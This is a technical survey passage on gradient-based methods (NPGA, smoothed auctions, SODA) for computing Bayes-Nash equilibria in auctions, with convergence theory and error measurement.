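In the auction with two bidders and uniform values, if the rival bids half their value, a bidder with value 0.8 who currently bids 0.3 should bid 0.4. If the rival's value is below 0.6, the bidder wins, and a slightly higher bid would only raise the price, so the derivative of the payoff is −1. If the rival's value is above 0.6, the bidder loses and would still lose with a slightly higher bid, so the derivative is 0. The average over all draws is −0.6, so the program lowers the bid. But the expected payoff is $2b(0.8-b)$, and its derivative at 0.3 is +0.4.

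Raising the bid from 0.30 to 0.31 costs 0.01 in the 60% of auctions the bidder already wins, or 0.006 on average. It also turns 2% of auctions from losses into wins worth 0.49 each, which adds 0.0098. The sampled derivative includes the cost but not the extra wins, because the payoff in each draw jumps at a single bid, and the chance that this is exactly the current bid is zero. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of −0.6, which is the wrong number.

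Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, trace the error in the sampled gradient to swapping the order of averaging and differentiation, which is not valid when the payoff jumps. In a first-price auction the sampled derivative is never positive, so bidders lower their bids at every step. When Heidekrüger and colleagues trained bidders this way, they all ended up bidding zero at every value.

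### Neural pseudogradient ascent

The way around this is to average the payoffs first and compare strategies afterwards. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, in *Learning to Bid*, do this with *neural pseudogradient ascent* (NPGA). It represents each strategy by a neural network, here a formula that turns a value into a bid and has many adjustable weights. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of ten nodes, which makes 141 weights for a bidder with one value and one bid. The last layer replaces negative bids with zero. Each round goes as follows:

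1. Draw a large batch of types for all players, typically 262,144 combinations.
2. Compute each player's average payoff $\varphi_0$ under the current strategies.
3. For each player, make 64 copies of the network and add random noise to all the weights of each copy. Compute the average payoff $\varphi_p$ of each copy $p$ against the other players' current strategies.
4. Average the noise vectors $z_p$, weighting each by how much its copy improved the payoff:

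$$\hat\nabla=\frac{1}{\sigma^2P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(\varphi_p-\varphi_0)\,z_p,$$

where $P$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise.

5. Move the weights a small step in the direction of $\hat\nabla$.

A strategy with a single weight shows how this recovers the missing gain. Suppose the bidder bids $sv$ with $s=0.4$, while the rival bids $v/2$. The expected payoff is $2s(1-s)/3$, or 0.16. Take two copies with noise of +0.05 and −0.05. The copy with $s=0.45$ earns 0.165 and the one with $s=0.35$ earns 0.1517. The formula gives

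$$\frac{0.005\times0.05+(-0.0083)\times(-0.05)}{0.0025\times2}\approx0.133,$$

which is the true derivative. The sampled derivative would give −0.267. The copy with $s=0.45$ wins 45% of auctions instead of 40%, or about 13,000 more in a batch of this size, and the comparison includes those wins. The noise must be large enough to change the outcome of some auctions, but larger noise blurs the payoff that the program is trying to climb.

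Heidekrüger and colleagues tested NPGA on 21 auctions, 18 of which have known equilibria. The networks started from truthful bidding. In first-price auctions of one item, they ran each case ten times, for 5,000 or 20,000 rounds:

| Values | Bidders | Distance from equilibrium bids | Ex ante loss | Largest interim loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $[0,10]$ | 2 | 0.007 | 0.0011 | 0.006 |
| Uniform on $[0,10]$ | 10 | 0.030 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
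| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.012 | 2.17 |

The distance is the root mean square difference in bids. With uniform values, the strategies are close to equilibrium by every measure. With ten bidders and normal values, the ex ante loss is still small, but some type loses about 180 times as much as the average one. That type almost certainly has an unusually high value, since a bidder with an ordinary value rarely wins against nine rivals and so has little to lose. NPGA improves the average over all types, so rare types have little effect on the gradient.

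In the local-local-global auction, NPGA came within 0.008 of the local bidders' equilibrium strategies in all six cases with known formulas. Under the first-price rule, where no equilibrium formula is known, the estimated ex ante loss was below 1% of each bidder's payoff. Each run took less than 70 minutes on one graphics processor.

On the auction with four local and two global bidders, NPGA took 81 minutes under the first-price rule and reached an ex ante loss of 0.0015 and an interim loss of 0.011. Heidekrüger and colleagues compared this with 54,384 core-hours for an early version of Bosshard and colleagues' program. The later version needed 3.2 core-hours for a similar interim loss, so NPGA has no clear advantage in speed on this auction. NPGA is easier to adapt, because it only needs to compute an auction's outcome from the bids, and it also handles values that depend on each other.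 Under the VCG-nearest rule, a round took 275 seconds and a run of 1,000 rounds took about 76 hours.

### Smoothing the auction

Kohring and colleagues change the auction so that ordinary derivatives work. Instead of giving the whole item to the highest bidder, the smoothed auction divides it. Bidder $i$ gets the share

$$x_i=\frac{e^{b_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\lambda}}$$

and pays the same share of the price. The *temperature* $\lambda$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the highest bidder's share approaches 1.

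Suppose $\lambda=0.01$ and the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.300 against a rival's 0.305. In the real auction the bidder loses, and the derivative is zero. In the smoothed auction the bidder gets 38% of the item, and raising the bid to 0.301 increases the share to 40%, which is worth about 0.012. Near misses like this one push the bid up by adding the gain from winning more often, which the sampled derivative left out.

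The smoothing distorts payoffs only slightly in this example. Averaged over the rival's uniform values, the expected payoff falls by $\lambda^2\pi^2/6$, or 0.00016, at a bid of 0.3 and at neighbouring bids, so the derivative is still 0.4. Kohring and colleagues derive a worst-case bound of about 0.034 for an auction like this one, some 200 times the actual loss here, and they found that actual errors were usually well below the bound. They prove that an ex ante ε-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an ex ante equilibrium of the original with a loss of at most ε plus a constant times $\lambda$. The proof requires strategies that rise strictly with the value and are never too flat, so it excludes strategies in which many types make the same bid.

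A very small $\lambda$ doesn't work either, because only the few draws with nearly equal bids then push the bid up. Their derivatives are huge, so the average is noisy. The best results came from values of $\lambda$ just below 0.01.

Kohring and colleagues compared this method with NPGA and with REINFORCE, a standard learning method that randomises the bids instead of the weights. In REINFORCE, the network outputs the centre $\mu$ of a normal distribution with spread $r$, the program draws the bid $b$ from it, and the update multiplies the payoff by $(b-\mu)/r^2$. On average, this moves $\mu$ towards bids that did well. The product is roughly the size of the payoff divided by $r$, so halving the spread doubles the noise. The equilibrium in these auctions has no randomness, so the spread must shrink as the strategy approaches it, which makes the estimates noisier.

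Each method ran for 2,000 rounds, with values uniform on $[0,1]$. In the eight-item auctions, each item sells separately and each bidder has an independent value for each item.

| Auction | Method | Distance from equilibrium bids | Largest interim loss | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, 1 item | NPGA | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.155 |
| First-price, 1 item | REINFORCE | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
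| First-price, 1 item | Smoothed auction | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| First-price, 8 items | NPGA | 0.104 | 0.127 | 0.206 |
| First-price, 8 items | REINFORCE | 0.187 | 0.331 | 0.012 |
| First-price, 8 items | Smoothed auction | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.012 |

For one item, the smoothed auction takes about 18 seconds and NPGA about five minutes. With eight items, both methods and REINFORCE become less accurate, the smoothed auction least of all. However, the smoothed auction requires differentiating through the auction's rules, whereas NPGA and REINFORCE need only the payoffs.

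### Dual averaging on a grid

Bichler and colleagues introduced *simultaneous online dual averaging* (SODA) in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*. SODA puts types and bids on a grid and adjusts the probability of each bid instead of the bid itself. It uses no neural networks or random draws. Each player's strategy is a distributional strategy, stored as a table whose entry $s_{kl}$ is the probability that the player has type $k$ and bids $l$. Row $k$ must add up to $f_k$, the prior probability of type $k$.

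Let $c_{kl}$ be the expected payoff of type $k$ from bid $l$ against the others' current strategies. The player's expected payoff is then

$$\sum_{k,l}s_{kl}\,c_{kl}.$$

This is linear in the player's own table because $c_{kl}$ depends only on the other players, so the gradient is the table of the $c_{kl}$. The jump in the payoff between losing and winning causes no problem, because it becomes a difference between two entries of $c$ and the program never differentiates with respect to a bid.

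Dual averaging adds up all the gradients so far and converts the total into a valid strategy. In the version that Bichler and colleagues use most, this amounts to multiplying each entry by a factor that grows with its payoff and then rescaling the row:

$$s_{kl}\;\leftarrow\;f_k\,\frac{s_{kl}\,e^{\eta c_{kl}}}{\sum_m s_{km}\,e^{\eta c_{km}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. All players update at the same time.

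For example, suppose there are two bidders. Each bidder's value is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, and each can bid 0, 0.25 or 0.5, with ties broken by a coin toss. Both start by choosing every bid equally often, and $\eta=10$.

| Value | | Bid 0 | Bid 0.25 | Bid 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Payoff at the start | 0.042 | 0 | −0.208 |
| 0.25 | Probability after one update | 57.4% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
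| 0.25 | Probability after two updates | 70.2% | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | Payoff at the start | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.208 |
| 0.75 | Probability after one update | 14.7% | 51.4% | 33.9% |
| 0.75 | Probability after two updates | 4.3% | 71.4% | 24.3% |

Further updates lead to bidding 0 at a value of 0.25 and 0.25 at a value of 0.75, which is an equilibrium of this small game.

If the step sizes add up to infinity and the strategies converge, the limit is an equilibrium of the discretised game. Suppose some type still uses a bid $b$ in the limit, although another bid $b'$ earns over $\delta > 0$ more. Once the payoffs are close enough to their limits, each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the ratio of the probability of $b'$ to that of $b$ by at least $e^{\eta\delta}$. The ratio then grows without bound, which is impossible because the probability of $b'$ can't exceed 1 and that of $b$ doesn't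 tend to zero. So every bid a type still uses in the limit is a best response, and no mixture of bids can do better because the payoff is linear in the bid probabilities.

Bichler and colleagues get this result from a more general theorem by Mertikopoulos and Zhou, which also requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. In their experiments, Bichler's group used steps proportional to $t^{-0.05}$ or $t^{-0.5}$ in round $t$, whose squares have an infinite sum. The direct argument doesn't need the finite-sum condition, because SODA computes its gradients without sampling noise. Since the program can run for only finitely many rounds, it also computes the loss within the grid. Linearity makes this easy, because the best response is the best bid in each row. The program stops when the loss falls below 0.01% of the payoff, or after 1,000 rounds.

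Bichler and colleagues prove that an ε-equilibrium on the grid has an ex ante loss in the original game of at most ε plus a term proportional to the grid spacing. The proof takes any strategy in the original game and rounds its types and bids to the grid. It rounds a bid up if a bidder of that type would want to win at that price, and down otherwise, so rounding adds only wins the bidder wants and removes only wins the bidder doesn't want. Rounding also changes payments by at most one step. A bidder who can use any bid therefore gains only slightly more than one who must stay on the grid.

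In the first-price auction with two bidders and 64 points for values and bids, the constants in the proof allow an extra loss of about 0.09. The expected payoff is only 0.167, so the guarantee is loose. It applies only to single-item auctions in which the highest bidder wins.

If the grid leaves no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, the limit can be a mixture of bids. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) finds that in many first-price auctions the set of possible outcomes shrinks towards the original equilibrium as the grid gets finer.

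### How SODA performed

Bichler and colleagues tested SODA on a laptop. They usually used 64 evenly spaced points for each type and bid, and a rule that nobody wins a tie. They ran each case from ten random starting strategies. To measure accuracy in the original game, they had one bidder play the computed strategy against rivals who played the known equilibrium, and compared that bidder's payoff with the payoff from the equilibrium strategy. The results below are for the exponential update.

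| Game | Bidders | Time | Payoff lost | Distance from equilibrium bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, risk-averse bidders | 2 | Under 1 s | 0.1% | 0.007–0.008 |
| Affiliated values | 2 | 15–16 s | 0.2% | 0.014 |
| Local-local-global, three payment rules | 3 | 8–34 s | 0–0.2% | 0.014–0.025 |
| Second-price, common value | 3 | 10–13 min | 0.7% | 0.034 |
| Split award, uniform costs | 2 | 2 min | 0.9% | 0.024 |

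Most of these distances are about one grid step, roughly 0.016 on $[0,1]$. Rounding alone would account for about 0.005 in the first row. NPGA took about 15 minutes on each of the games that Bichler and colleagues compared. It was more accurate, with a distance of 0.009, in the common-value auction, where the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value.

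Using an ordinary gradient step instead of the exponential update, followed by a projection back onto the valid tables, solved the common-value auction in 7 to 9 seconds with a distance of 0.018. Other update rules gave similar payoffs in most games, but the initial step size had to suit the game and the rule, and ranged from 0.01 to 100.

The split-award auction was harder. The buyer can give a contract to one of two suppliers or divide it equally between them, and each supplier names a price for the whole contract and a price for half. Each type therefore has $64\times64$ pairs of prices to choose from, and the program ran out of memory unless it used only 32 types. Two of the update rules performed poorly. With uniform costs, fictitious play lost 18% of the payoff and the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way to the best response in each round, lost 19%.

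When costs were drawn from a truncated normal distribution, the computed strategy earned 6% more than the equilibrium strategy. Bichler and colleagues attribute this to suppliers asking for slightly higher prices than in equilibrium. But no strategy can earn more than an equilibrium strategy against rivals who play the equilibrium, so the benchmark can't be exact.

This auction also has several equilibria. In one, a single supplier wins the whole contract. In the others, both suppliers ask the same high price for half the contract and share it. SODA always ended near the sharing equilibrium most profitable for the suppliers, and *Learning to Bid* reports that NPGA also converges to the most profitable one. A buyer who relied on these programs would not learn that the same rules also allow an equilibrium with tougher competition.

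SODA also produced strategies for games without known formulas. In a *Tullock contest*, every contestant pays for their effort, and the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to a power $r$. SODA reached its target loss in under 0.1 seconds with two identical contestants, and in under two seconds when one was stronger. These results include $r=1.5$, for which nobody has proved that a pure equilibrium exists. The highest effort need not win, so the error bound for single-item auctions doesn't apply, and the target loss is guaranteed only on the grid. Earlier analysis had left open whether risk aversion raises the seller's revenue in all-pay auctions with two bidders, and SODA's strategies imply that it does.

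The main limit is the number of bidders. In general, the program has to sum over $K\cdot L^n$ combinations for $K$ types, $L$ bids and $n$ bidders. With 64 types and 64 bids, that is about 262,000 terms for two bidders, 17 million for three and over four trillion for six. If the bidders are alike and have independent values, the program needs only the distribution of the highest rival bid, and the number of bidders no longer affects the running time.

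### Combining gradients with best responses

Gradient-based search uses only local information about payoffs, so it can stop before it finds the best strategy. Suppose that in a first-price auction a rival's bid is uniform on $[0,0.1]$ half the time and uniform on $[0.4,0.5]$ otherwise. A bidder with value 1 who bids 0.1 wins half the time and expects 0.45. A slightly higher or lower bid earns less, but a bid of 0.5 wins for certain and earns 0.5.

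Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, use two loops for symmetric games. They estimate gradients from random perturbations of a network, as neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA) does. The inner loop trains a best response to the current strategy, and the outer loop changes the strategy to reduce what that response gains. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, train both at the same time, the responses to increase their gain and the strategies to reduce it. A second version keeps several candidate responses for each player and uses the best of them in each round. Both versions outperformed earlier methods on a range of continuous games.

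Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response*, use best responses to speed up equilibrium learning in auctions with many bidders. In a standard symmetric auction, the convergence rate of existing methods depends quadratically on the number of bidders. Their method computes the gradient from a formula and minimises the distance between each strategy and its best response. Near the equilibrium, its convergence rate does not depend on the number of bidders.

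### Several stages and randomised policies

In a game with several stages, a strategy must also account for what has happened so far. If a seller auctions two items one after the other, the bid for the second can depend on who won the first and at what price. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) applies deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, to sequential auctions, elimination contests and games in which one player moves before the others. The networks played against each other and found equilibria in models that nobody had solved analytically. They also found new equilibria, in which bidders use different strategies, in well-studied sequential auctions.

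*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) compares learning methods on takeover auctions, modelled as zero-sum games, in which bidders can pay for more information before they bid. The best learning methods were PPO and PPG, two refinements of REINFORCE that also learn randomised policies. They clearly beat neural-network versions of fictitious play and of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, but the learning rate was tuned only for PPO and PPG. Exact solvers were faster and more accurate on every game small enough to store in a table.

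## Whether gradient search can be relied on to converge

The gradient methods in the previous section reached the known equilibrium in almost every auction on which researchers tested them. This is puzzling because the same kind of learning never converges in many other games. For example, suppose player 1 chooses a number $x$ and player 2 a number $y$, both between −1 and 1, and player 2 pays player 1 the product $xy$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $h$, $x$ changes by $hy$ and $y$ by $-hx$, so the players circle the equilibrium and their squared distance from it grows by a factor of $1+h^2$ per round.

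In games with finitely many actions, gradient learning can also become chaotic. Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games every learning dynamic fails to reach an equilibrium from at least some starting points. A program that succeeds on test cases with known answers may therefore still fail to converge in a new game. Convergence is guaranteed only if the game has some property that rules out cycles.

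### Monotonicity and the Minty condition

Let $s$ stand for the strategies of all players together and $g(s)$ for the list of gradients, each player's own payoff differentiated with respect to their own strategy. Write $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the sum of products of matching entries (an integral over types if strategies are functions). A game is *monotone* if, for any two sets of strategies $s$ and $s'$,

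$$\langle g(s)-g(s'),\,s-s'\rangle\le 0.$$

With a single player, this means that the payoff is concave, so that its slope never increases as the player moves in one direction. The *Minty condition* is weaker and concerns only comparisons with an equilibrium $s^*$:

$$\langle g(s),\,s-s^*\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every } s.$$

If the game is monotone, the gradient $g(s)$ never points away from the equilibrium $s^*$. No player can gain from a small change in their own strategy at $s^*$, so $\langle g(s^*),s-s^*\rangle\le0$, and monotonicity then gives $\langle g(s),s-s^*\rangle\le0$ for every strategy profile $s$.

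If the Minty inequality is strict everywhere except at the equilibrium $s^*$, every sufficiently small gradient step shortens the distance to $s^*$. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, call this strict version variational stability. Strict monotonicity implies it, but some games that are not monotone have it too. According to *Agentic Markets* (2025), learning converges from any starting point if the strict inequality holds for all strategies, and from points near the equilibrium if it holds only there.

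The duopoly satisfies the monotonicity condition. A firm's gradient is $2-c-\bar q-2q$, where $\bar q$ is the rival's average output. If two sets of strategies differ by $\Delta_1(c)$ and $\Delta_2(c)$, the left side of the condition is at most $-\mathbb E[\Delta_1^2]-\mathbb E[\Delta_2^2]$. The same bound, with one term per firm, holds for any number of firms. Small gradient steps therefore converge to the equilibrium even in the three-firm market, where full best responses alternated forever.

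If equality is allowed, neither condition rules out cycles. In the game with payoff $xy$, the gradient $(y,-x)$ is always at right angles to $(x,y)$, so both conditions hold with equality, but the players circle the equilibrium at the origin. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) lists dual averaging, the method SODA uses, among those that can cycle this way. *Extragradient* methods avoid the problem. They take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and then move from the original point in that direction. In the example, an update with step size $h$ multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-h^2+h^4$, which is below 1 for small $h$.

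### What happens in auctions

Bichler and colleagues checked both conditions for first-price and second-price auctions. They used continuous strategies because a violation on a grid might be caused by the discretization. They assumed that all bidders share one increasing strategy $\beta$, and their counterexamples use two bidders with uniformly distributed values.

Neither auction is monotone, but the second-price auction satisfies the Minty condition because its gradient at value $v$, $(v-\beta(v))/\beta'(v)$, always pushes a bid towards the bidder's true value, which is the equilibrium bid. Bichler and colleagues show that a method related to extragradient, though fairly demanding computationally, is therefore guaranteed to find this equilibrium.

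In the first-price auction the gradient is

$$\frac{v-\beta(v)}{\beta'(v)}-v,$$

where the first term is the gain from winning more often and the second the cost of paying more. Suppose both bidders bid $0.8v$ for values up to 0.5 and $0.3+0.2v$ above that. No type bids less than the equilibrium bid of $v/2$, so every gradient ought to be negative. But at a value of 0.75, where the bid is 0.45, the rival's bids are so close together that raising the bid by 0.01 beats another 5% of rivals. This gains 0.015 and costs 0.0075, so the bid moves up, further from the equilibrium bid of 0.375. Low-value bidders move in the right direction, but the Minty expression adds up to −0.009 for the lower half of values and +0.019 for the upper half. The total is positive, which violates the condition.

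Bichler and colleagues show that such violations also occur arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. They also plot the gradients for all strategies that consist of two straight pieces. Paths that follow these gradients bend where the condition fails, but they lead to the equilibrium from every starting point. Starting from slopes of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the first slope rises to about 0.86 before falling towards 0.5.

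Bichler and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium is the only resting point among strategies whose slope stays above some positive minimum. So if gradient learning converges within this class, it converges to the equilibrium. The proof does not rule out cycling or divergence.

### Learning without regret

Another approach is to study the players' average behavior over all rounds, without requiring their strategies to converge. A learner has *no regret* if, in the long run, no type would have earned more on average by making one fixed bid in every round. Many simple algorithms have this property, including dual averaging and projected gradient ascent with suitable step sizes.

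If all players learn without regret, their average behaviour approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over the strategies of all players together, under which

$$\mathbb E_{\beta\sim\sigma}\big[\bar u_i(v_i,\beta_i(v_i),\beta_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\beta\sim\sigma}\big[\bar u_i(v_i,b',\beta_{-i})\big]$$

for every player $i$, type $v_i$ and fixed action $b'$. Strategies may be correlated, because learners react to one another over time. Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition, but so can outcomes that look nothing like one.

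*On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) discusses an example by Feldman and colleagues. Two bidders both value an item at 1, and both know this. In the only Nash equilibrium they bid 1 and earn nothing. Now suppose that in each round both make the same random bid, which is at most $b$ with probability $1/(e(1-b))$, for $b$ between 0 and $1-1/e\approx0.632$. The average bid is $1-2/e\approx0.264$, about a quarter of the equilibrium price. Each bidder wins half the time and earns $1/e\approx0.368$ on average. A bidder who always bids $b'$ instead wins with probability $1/(e(1-b'))$ and gains $1-b'$ each time, so the average is still $1/e$. No fixed bid does better, but a bidder who could see each round's common bid in advance would bid slightly more.

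Ahunbay and Bichler show that in the all-pay auction with private values, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, provided that all bidders use the same strategy in each round, strategies are smooth and never decreasing, and the prior meets mild conditions. On a grid, the coarse correlated equilibria approach the Bayes-Nash equilibrium as the grid gets finer. For two bidders, they also used a linear program to compute the outcome furthest from equilibrium on grids of up to 21 points, and its distance shrank roughly in proportion to the grid spacing.

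In the first-price auction, the same result requires a strictly concave distribution function or strategies that always strictly increase, because bidders may prefer sharing the item at a low price to winning it for certain at their equilibrium bid. For example, if two bidders both bid zero and a coin toss decides the winner, a bidder with a value of 0.9 has an expected payoff of 0.45.

| Distribution function | Equilibrium bid at value 0.9 | Payoff from winning for certain at that bid |
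|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt v$ (concave) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| $v$ (uniform) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $v^2$ (convex) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With the convex prior, a bidder who has been sharing the item at a low price does not gain by returning to the equilibrium bid. The common bid has to vary between rounds, as in the example by Feldman and colleagues, so that no single higher bid wins at a low price in every round. Ahunbay and Bichler construct examples in which high-value bidders collude like this and no type has any regret. Bell-shaped priors are also convex over part of their range, so the no-regret property alone can't explain why gradient methods find the equilibrium for them.

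### Deviations that a gradient step can make

Gradient learners satisfy more than the no-regret condition. Building on this, Bürgermeister and colleagues define a smaller set of outcomes, the *semicoarse correlated equilibria*. They consider a finite grid of types and bids on which every type holds a probability for each bid. An outcome belongs to the set if no type gains from any of a family of small shifts in these probabilities. A shift in the family must satisfy three conditions:

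- It keeps the total probability at 1.
- It never takes probability from a bid that has none.
- It is the gradient of a quadratic function, so it can't make probability flow around in a circle.

The family contains the deviations that must be unprofitable in a coarse correlated equilibrium, and some others. In a *correlated equilibrium*, which is stricter, a player also can't gain by changing one particular bid whenever it comes up.

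| Deviation by one type | Coarse | Semicoarse | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bid 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange the bids 0.2 and 0.3 wherever they occur | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bid 0.3 in place of 0.2 and keep all other bids | No | No | Yes |

Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that the average behaviour of players who use projected gradient ascent ends up in the semicoarse set. Linear constraints describe this set, so a linear program can gauge its size by finding the member furthest from the equilibrium of the continuous auction.

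For two bidders and the prior $v^2$, which allows no-regret learners to collude, the largest squared distance is roughly $1/(10\xi)$ when types and bids come in steps of $1/\xi$. With 30 steps, the root mean square difference in bids is therefore at most about 0.06. The program for 30 steps had about 180,000 variables and took 11 minutes. If the pattern continued, reducing the difference to 0.01 would take 1,000 steps, and the number of variables grows with the fourth power of $\xi$.

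The semicoarse sets shrink slowly when the distribution function is very convex or when the bidders' values are almost certain. If both bidders are known to value the item at 1, the semicoarse set remains much larger than the set of correlated equilibria. Bürgermeister and colleagues say that their evidence for the shrinking is numerical and that a full theory of convergence is still missing. Their theorem assumes exact expected gradients, whereas most programs estimate gradients from samples.

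*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) settles the case of known values by using cubic functions instead of quadratic ones. Values and bids are whole numbers, the two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent, and the others may bid anything up to their own values. If the highest value exceeds the second-highest by more than 2, the average price converges to the second-highest value and the winner's average value for the item converges to the highest. With values of 100 and 60, for example, the average price approaches 60. If the gap is 2 or less, the average price is at least the second-highest value minus 2.

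All these results describe averages over a whole run. The current strategies may keep changing while the average converges, so a program that returns its last strategy needs a different guarantee.

### Lyapunov functions

When the Minty condition holds strictly, the distance to the equilibrium falls throughout the search. Even if the distance sometimes rises, the search may have a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along every path of the search. It is like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which keeps falling while the pendulum swings past its resting point. A search that stays within a bounded set and has a suitable Lyapunov function must converge to the equilibrium rather than cycle.

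Höhener and Bichler (2026), in *Stability Beyond Minty*, look for such functions in *Bertrand competition*, where firms with private costs each set a price and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. The quantity sold at price $p$ is $(1-p)^k$, with $k$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. With two firms and uniform costs, a firm with cost $c$ sets an equilibrium price of $(1+c)/2$ when $k=0$, the mirror image of bidding $v/2$ in an auction, and $(1+2c)/3$ when $k=1$.

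The Minty condition provably fails in every neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A counterexample is the equilibrium line made slightly flatter over a short range of the lowest costs and slightly steeper over the next range of equal length, so that it dips below the original line and rejoins it. Where the line is flatter, rivals' prices are closer together and undercutting them pays more, so the gradient pushes prices further down. Where it is steeper, the gradient pushes prices back up, but less strongly, because the gain from undercutting depends on one over the slope, which rises more when the slope falls than it drops when the slope rises by the same amount. The dip can be arbitrarily small.

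To find a Lyapunov function anyway, Höhener and Bichler restrict strategies to two, three or four straight segments, so that a strategy is a short list of slopes. They then use a solver to search for a polynomial in these slopes. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, which avoids having to check it at infinitely many points. For instance, $x^2-2xy+2y^2$ equals $(x-y)^2+y^2$, so it can't be negative. The solver looks for similar forms which ensure that the function is positive away from the equilibrium and falls along the search path, including where a slope has reached its permitted limit.

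The experiments covered 243 cases, combining 27 markets, three numbers of segments and three gradient update rules. The solver returned a candidate function for every case, including 111 in which Höhener and Bichler had verified that the Minty condition fails. With the ordinary gradient step, a quadratic function was always enough. In six cases the required rate of decrease had been rounded to zero, so those candidates can show at most that the function never rises, which doesn't imply convergence. In another 15 the rate was below 0.00001, where rounding errors in the solver matter more.

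An exact certificate of this kind covers every starting strategy in the restricted family, which no number of test runs could do. It also covers noisy gradients if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But it applies only to one market, one number of segments and one update rule, with all firms sharing a single strategy whose slopes are at least 0.004. The solver works with rounded numbers, so its output is strong numerical evidence but not a proof. The equilibrium must also be known before the search, because the polynomial is built around it. Höhener and Bichler chose cost distributions for which the equilibrium is a straight line, which any number of segments can represent exactly.

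### A convergence proof for first-price auctions

In November 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, proved convergence for continuous strategies, without segments. Their Lyapunov function is the largest error of any type instead of the average squared error. The two-bidder auction with uniform values shows why this works. Let $y(v)=\beta(v)-v/2$ be the error at value $v$, and consider the type with the largest error. If the strategy is smooth there, the error is neither rising nor falling with value, so $\beta$ has the same slope as the equilibrium strategy, 1/2. The gradient at this type is then

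$$\frac{v-(v/2+y)}{1/2}-v=-2y,$$

which always reduces the error. In the two-piece example, the average squared error rises at first, but the largest error, 0.15 at a value of 0.5, falls from the start.

Most of the proof deals with strategies that have kinks or flat stretches, where the gradient formula divides by zero. The theorem covers every continuous starting strategy in which bids never fall as values rise and always lie between zero and the bidder's value. These include strategies in which many types make the same bid, so the pooling that worried Ahunbay and Bichler does not stop this kind of learning from converging. The result extends to auctions of several identical units in which each bidder wants one and winners pay their own bids, and to Bertrand competition in which the quantity sold doesn't depend on the price. It does not cover all-pay auctions, risk-averse bidders or price-sensitive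 demand, so for price-sensitive demand the numerical certificates remain the main evidence.

Convergence slows sharply as the number of bidders $n$ grows. With two bidders, the largest error falls exponentially in learning time $t$, but with $n\ge3$ it falls like $t^{-1/(n-2)}$. With ten bidders, halving the error can therefore take 256 times as long. This happens because a bidder with a low value almost never beats nine rivals, so the gradient at that value is tiny.

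The theorem assumes that all players use one common strategy and update it together. This excludes no equilibrium in a symmetric first-price auction, where the only equilibrium is symmetric. However, the theorem does not cover players who start from different strategies, use different step sizes or estimate their gradients separately. It also does not apply directly to the two main methods of the previous section, because neural pseudogradient ascent adjusts weights that affect many types at once, and SODA adjusts a table of probabilities. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener instead provide their own grid algorithm, which has error bounds and keeps the slope of the strategy above a fixed minimum.

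None of these results shows that gradient search reaches the equilibrium when bidders draw their values from different priors, although explicit formulas are usually missing in that case. Anyone who solves such an auction numerically has to check the answer afterward by measuring the utility loss.

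## Measuring how far the answer is from equilibrium

To measure ε, a program usually tries only some actions for only some types and estimates the payoffs from samples. Each of these shortcuts can make the reported ε wrong.

### An equilibrium only on its own grid

The auction where bidders can only bid zero is an extreme case of the false precision problem. Milder restrictions on bids hide smaller errors in the same way.

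In the first-price auction with two bidders, uniform values and bids in steps of 1/6, the equilibrium is to bid 0 at values below 1/4, 1/6 at values from 1/4 to 1/2, and 1/3 at values above 1/2. Neither bidder can gain by switching to another bid on the grid, so ε = 0 there.

If any bid is now allowed, a bidder with value 1 who expects 1/2 from bidding 1/3 can bid slightly more, win for certain and get almost 2/3, so the gain is 1/6. With steps of 1/4 the highest bid is 1/4, and the same bidder gains $\frac34-\frac12=\frac14$. With steps of 1/10 the gain is 1/10. In all three cases the gain is one bid step, which fits Bichler and colleagues' result that a grid adds an error proportional to its spacing.

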